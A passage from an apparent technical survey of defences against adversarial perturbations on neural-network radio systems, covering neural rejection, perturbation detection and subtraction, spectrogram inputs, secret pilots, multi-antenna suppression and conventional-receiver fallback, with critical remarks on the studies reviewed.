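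They do not say whether the attack on the smoothed models averaged its gradients over the added noise, as an attacker who knew about the smoothing would. A better attack could only lower the accuracies, so the results for activity recognition would still be poor, but the good results for identification might be overstated.

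## Defences that detect, reject or remove a perturbation

A receiver can also leave its model unchanged and either refuse to classify a suspicious signal or clean the signal before classifying it. Other measures change the radio link to make it harder for an attacker's transmitter to deliver an effective perturbation. Researchers have tested rejection and cleaning mainly with perturbations added by computer. Most of the radio-link measures come from work on ordinary jamming or have only been proposed.

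### Refusing to classify

An ordinary classifier always picks a label, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. Neural rejection adds the option of giving no answer. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, applied it to the modulation classifier VT-CNN2. They took the numbers from the network's last feature layer, from which the network normally computes its class scores, and passed them to a second classifier called a support vector machine. For each class, this machine computes the score

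$$S(\xi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|\xi-\xi_i\|^2} + b$$

Here $\xi$ holds the features of the received signal and $\xi_i$ those of a stored training signal. The sign $y_i$ is +1 if the stored signal belongs to the class and −1 otherwise. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly a stored signal's influence decreases with distance. The system assigns the label with the highest score if that score exceeds a threshold. If the features lie far from every stored signal, the exponentials are close to zero, each score is about $b$, and the system normally rejects the signal.

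A higher threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more clean signals. The team set the threshold so that the system rejected 10 percent of the clean signals it would otherwise have classified correctly. This would lower a classifier's accuracy on clean signals from 69 percent to about 62 percent, whether or not anyone is attacking.

In the test, the attacker knew the whole system, computed universal perturbations from 50 random training signals, and added ten of these perturbations in turn to 5,490 test signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. When the perturbation was as strong as the noise (a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB), the system's accuracy was almost 20 percent higher than the undefended network's.

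The attack algorithm counts a rejected signal as a failed attack. If the accuracy figure also does, part of the gain comes from signals that the receiver left unclassified. Rejecting a signal is better than mislabelling it, but either result is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a spectrum monitor from identifying signals.

The attack may also have been too weak, possibly because of another case of gradient masking. Its gradient contains the same exponential as the score, so the gradient shrinks when the features are far from the stored signals. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the largest value the team considered, a distance of 30 reduces the exponential to about 0.0001.

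### Detectors trained against an attacker

Bahramali and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish their generated perturbations from Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. They measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of perturbations detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The score was nearly 1, the maximum, at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −6 dB. Penalising the generator for detectable perturbations lowered the score to 0.61 and weakened the attack slightly. A heavier penalty lowered it to 0.53, close to guessing, but weakened the attack much more. A detector can therefore limit the damage even when the attacker evades it.

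This detector examined the perturbation alone, without a legitimate signal, which made its task easier but meant it could not use the rise in total power. If the signal-to-noise ratio is normally 20 dB, a perturbation at −6 dB relative to the signal raises the combined noise and interference by 14 dB, which any receiver can measure. Ordinary interference also causes such a rise, so the measurement does not identify an attack.

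The satellite fingerprinting attack described earlier needed a perturbation of only −40 to −30 dB relative to the signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, a perturbation at −30 dB raises the noise by 0.04 dB. Smailes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, monitoring the signal-to-noise ratio over time, because some of their jamming signals contain short, strong bursts.

The defence they did test works against replayed messages. While training a generator to remove the traces of an attacker's radio, they also trained a second network to find those traces. As a detector, this network had an equal error rate of 0.4 percent, even when the team replaced the radios with others of the same type. On older recordings made with a type of radio it had not seen, its error rate was 15.9 percent, while the original fingerprinting system, SatIQ, had a rate of 7.7 percent when both compared each message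 with 16 stored examples. With one stored example, the rates were 19.4 and 18.8 percent.

These results do not apply to jamming, because a jammed message still comes from the satellite. Against jamming, Smailes and colleagues propose averaging over several messages, so that the attacker has to disturb them all. But their jamming signals also worked on messages that were not used to design them, so an attacker could send the same signal each time.

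### Estimating the perturbation and subtracting it

A receiver knows the pilots in advance, so it can work out what an attacker has added to them. In a simulation without a fading channel, a repeated perturbation $v$ turns the known pilot signal $X_m$ into $Y_m = X_m + v + W_m$, where $W_m$ is noise. The receiver subtracts the pilots and averages over $M$ transmissions:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(Y_m - X_m) = v + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m$$

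Bahramali and colleagues used 10,000 pilot signals to estimate the perturbation, which reduces the noise power in the estimate $\hat v$ by 40 dB. Subtracting $\hat v$ from later signals removed almost all the effect of a single universal perturbation.

On a real link, the pilot $X_m$ arrives as $HX_m$, and the receiver does not know the channel $H$. If the pilot is always the same, the receiver cannot tell a constant perturbation from part of the channel. Varying the pilot's sign between transmissions lets the receiver separate the two, because the channel's contribution changes sign with the pilot while the perturbation stays the same.

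A harder problem is that the perturbation must arrive with the same phase every time. Ten thousand inputs of 128 samples last 1.28 seconds at a million samples per second. If the attacker's carrier frequency differs by one hertz, the perturbation rotates 1.28 times in that period, and at most 19 percent of its amplitude remains in the average. Real offsets reach thousands of hertz, so the receiver would have to measure and correct this rotation first. A spectrum monitor that receives signals from unknown transmitters has no known pilots, so it cannot use the method.

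The attacker can respond by changing the perturbation each time, so that averaging recovers only what the perturbations have in common. Bahramali and colleagues' first generator produced perturbations so similar that subtracting their average still weakened the attack. The team then trained the generator to make successive perturbations differ, and the defence stopped working.

They also tested a defender who knows the generator's structure and has the attacker's training data. This defender trained a similar generator and subtracted its output, which increased the errors. Chang and colleagues later found the same with their own attack. Only a defender with the attacker's exact weights removed the effect. Even those weights should not be enough if the perturbations differ strongly from one another, because the defender would also need the random number used to generate each one.

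### Cleaning and changing the model's input

An autoencoder can learn to turn perturbed signals back into clean ones without estimating the perturbation. *Spiking Neural Network* (2025) proposes this for the preambles used in device authentication. Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, used it in a link whose transmitter perturbs its own preamble to hide its identity from an eavesdropper. The intended receiver trained its autoencoder on these perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB and could still identify devices at other power levels. But this receiver cooperates with the transmitter and knows how the perturbations are made. The autoencoder that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested against an attacker did much worse.

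Yuan and Sahay focused mainly on the eavesdropper, which is the model under attack in their study. Its input is a spectrogram instead of the raw IQ samples. It divides the 256 samples of the preamble into overlapping segments, multiplies each segment by a smooth window and computes its frequency content. This gives 600 numbers, one for each of 50 frequencies in each of 12 time segments.

The transmitter computed its perturbations for a model that takes raw samples as input. Most of their energy fell at the lowest or highest frequencies, while the spectrogram classifier relied mainly on the middle ones. The spectrogram's window still leaks some energy between frequencies, but with a bell-shaped window the leakage falls rapidly with distance in frequency, to about 1 percent of the peak at three standard deviations from the perturbation's band.

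The study used Wi-Fi recordings from 30 devices, and the classifier had to decide whether a device was trusted. Without an attack, the spectrogram classifier was right 87.9 percent of the time, and the receiver's model on raw samples was right 88.4 percent of the time. Under PGD, the accuracy of an eavesdropper that read raw samples fell to 20 percent. The spectrogram classifier's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent if its layers differed from those of the model the transmitter had used, and fell to 60 percent if they were the same.

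The precision and recall that Yuan and Sahay report imply that roughly three quarters of the test signals belonged to one class, so a classifier that always named that class would come close to the 80 percent accuracy. The spectrogram prevented the attack from forcing wrong answers, but accuracy alone does not show how well the classifier could still tell devices apart.

The spectrogram also protects the eavesdropper only if the transmitter doesn't know about it. When the transmitter knew and computed its perturbation for the spectrogram, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to a low level as the power rose. Adesina and colleagues likewise note only that perturbations made for time-domain models do not necessarily work on frequency-domain ones. Ma and colleagues' LoRa classifiers also take spectrograms as input, and perturbations designed for those spectrograms fooled them.

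### Unpredictable pilots and timing

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, simulated an attack that depends on known pilots. A phone estimates the downlink channel from the base station's pilots, and a neural network compresses the estimate before the phone sends it back. The attacker disturbs the pilots, so the compressed report describes the wrong channel even though it arrives without bit errors and passes every check.

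The attacker knew the networks, the pilot sequence and its schedule, and was synchronised in time and frequency. Where there was a strong direct path, an attack transmitted with 4 dB less energy than the pilots raised the error in the reconstructed channel from 8 to 121 percent of the channel's power. Gaussian noise of equal energy raised it to 9 percent. Zhai and colleagues stress the need to protect the pilots, but the only defence they tested was adversarial training, which roughly halved the error under a recomputed attack.

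Secret pilots would scramble a perturbation as it enters the channel estimate. The perturbation adds $GV/X$ to the estimate, where $X$ is the pilot. If only the legitimate radios know the phase of each pilot, dividing by $X$ rotates every element of the perturbation by an angle that the attacker cannot predict. With 64 equally important pilots, scrambling typically reduces the first-order effect of an aligned perturbation from 64 units to 8, so the attacker would need 64 times the power to restore it.

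RAFA's results suggest how much this could help. The attacker's channel scrambles the perturbation in a similar way, and without a correction for it, RAFA did no more damage to FIRE than noise. Changing the pilots' positions might also help neural receivers, since Saini and colleagues found that the perturbations that worked on new channels were concentrated on OFDM symbols with pilots. They did not test either change.

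Secret pilots require a shared key, which a device lacks before it connects. The signals it uses to find the network must therefore remain public. A neural receiver would also have to learn many pilot layouts instead of one.

Random timing is easier to introduce, because a receiver can start a classifier's input window at a random point. Flowers and colleagues in effect tested this by moving the window, which weakened perturbations fitted to one signal. Random timing would do little against a universal perturbation that tolerates shifts.

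A transmitter can also spoil an attacker's training data by behaving unpredictably. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) studied a jammer that learns to predict successful transmissions. The transmitter deliberately made a few wrong decisions about when to use the channel, which kept the jammer from learning a reliable model. The same defence might hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate model by observing a radio, but the study dealt with jamming rather than adversarial perturbations.

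### Suppressing a second transmitter with several antennas

A signal from another place reaches a receiver's antennas with a different pattern of strengths and phases. Suppose the legitimate signal $x$ reaches two antennas through the channels $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the perturbation $v$ reaches them through $g_1$ and $g_2$. Leaving out noise, the receiver can combine the two recordings as

$$y_1 - \frac{g_1}{g_2}\,y_2 = \Big(h_1 - \frac{g_1}{g_2}\,h_2\Big)x$$

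The method removes the perturbation whatever its shape, timing or phase. Unlike subtraction, it also tolerates a carrier frequency offset, because the offset rotates the perturbation equally at both antennas. However, it also removes part of the legitimate signal. With independent channels, an ideal receiver loses on average half of the signal's energy with two antennas, and less than 2 percent with 64. An attacker with several antennas can produce several patterns, and the receiver loses the same amount of energy again for each one it removes.

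The receiver first has to learn $g_1/g_2$. This is easy if the attacker transmits continuously, as RAFA does, because the receiver can measure the pattern while the legitimate transmitter is silent. Marti and Studer (2023), in *Universal MIMO Jammer Mitigation via Secret Temporal Subspace Embeddings*, point out that a smarter jammer can pause during the measurement or keep changing its pattern.

One defence spreads the data over more time samples than it needs, using a transform known only to the transmitter and receiver. When the receiver reverses the transform, the data returns to its original positions and the attacker's energy spreads over the whole block. Some positions then contain only noise and the attacker's signal, so the receiver can measure that signal's pattern there. The extra samples reduce the data rate. *Universal MIMO Jammer Mitigation* (Marti and Studer, 2024) simulates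 three receivers of this kind and adds versions that need less computation or no secret shared by all users.

These simulations used ordinary jammers, so we can only infer that the secret transform should also destroy a perturbation's carefully chosen shape. Saini and colleagues mention that a receiver could estimate an attacker's channel, but they left this out of their attack.

### Falling back to a conventional receiver

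A base station could record each block and decode it again with a conventional receiver if the neural receiver's result fails its checksum. This would require extra computation only after a failure. Where no checksum exists, as in modulation classification, the receiver could compare the outputs of two methods and treat the result as unreliable when they disagree. Saini and colleagues did not test such a backup.

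A conventional receiver would help if the perturbation affected it only as ordinary noise does. In the simulation, ordinary noise caused far fewer block errors than the perturbation at the same power. But a conventional receiver also needs the pilots to estimate the channel. If pilots filled two of the 14 OFDM symbols and a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB fell entirely on those two, it would have about 70 percent of the pilots' power, which could ruin the conventional channel estimate as well.

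Falling back also reduces throughput. At the corner in Chen and colleagues' corridor test, an attacker would cut it by three quarters just by triggering the fallback.

### Attackers who need neither synchronisation nor the current channel

Secret pilots and random timing make alignment harder, but they do not hide the attacker's own channel. A router could do that by changing the relative phases of its antennas from one beacon to the next, so that an eavesdropper measures a different pattern each time. Ordinary users would not notice, because they estimate the channel anew from every beacon. This idea is also untested. Zhai and colleagues' results show when hiding the channel would be worthwhile:

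| Path from attacker to phone | Error if the attacker knows only the channel's statistics | Error if the attacker knows the current channel |
|---|---|---|
| Strong direct path | 121 percent | 134 percent |
| Weaker direct path | 94 percent | 136 percent |
| No direct path | 14 percent | 134 percent |

The errors are fractions of the true channel's power, and the transmitted energy is the same as before. Hiding the current channel from the attacker removes nearly all of the attack's effect when there is no direct path, but when there is one, the attacker can get most of the information it needs from the channel's statistics.

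Chang and colleagues' generator works without synchronisation or knowledge of the current channel, and it attacks the data symbols of learned links. Random timing and secret pilots would therefore do little against it. Suppression with several antennas should still work, because it does not depend on what the attacker knows.

The radio measures do not affect a malicious program in an Open RAN controller, but neural rejection could be applied to the data the program changes.
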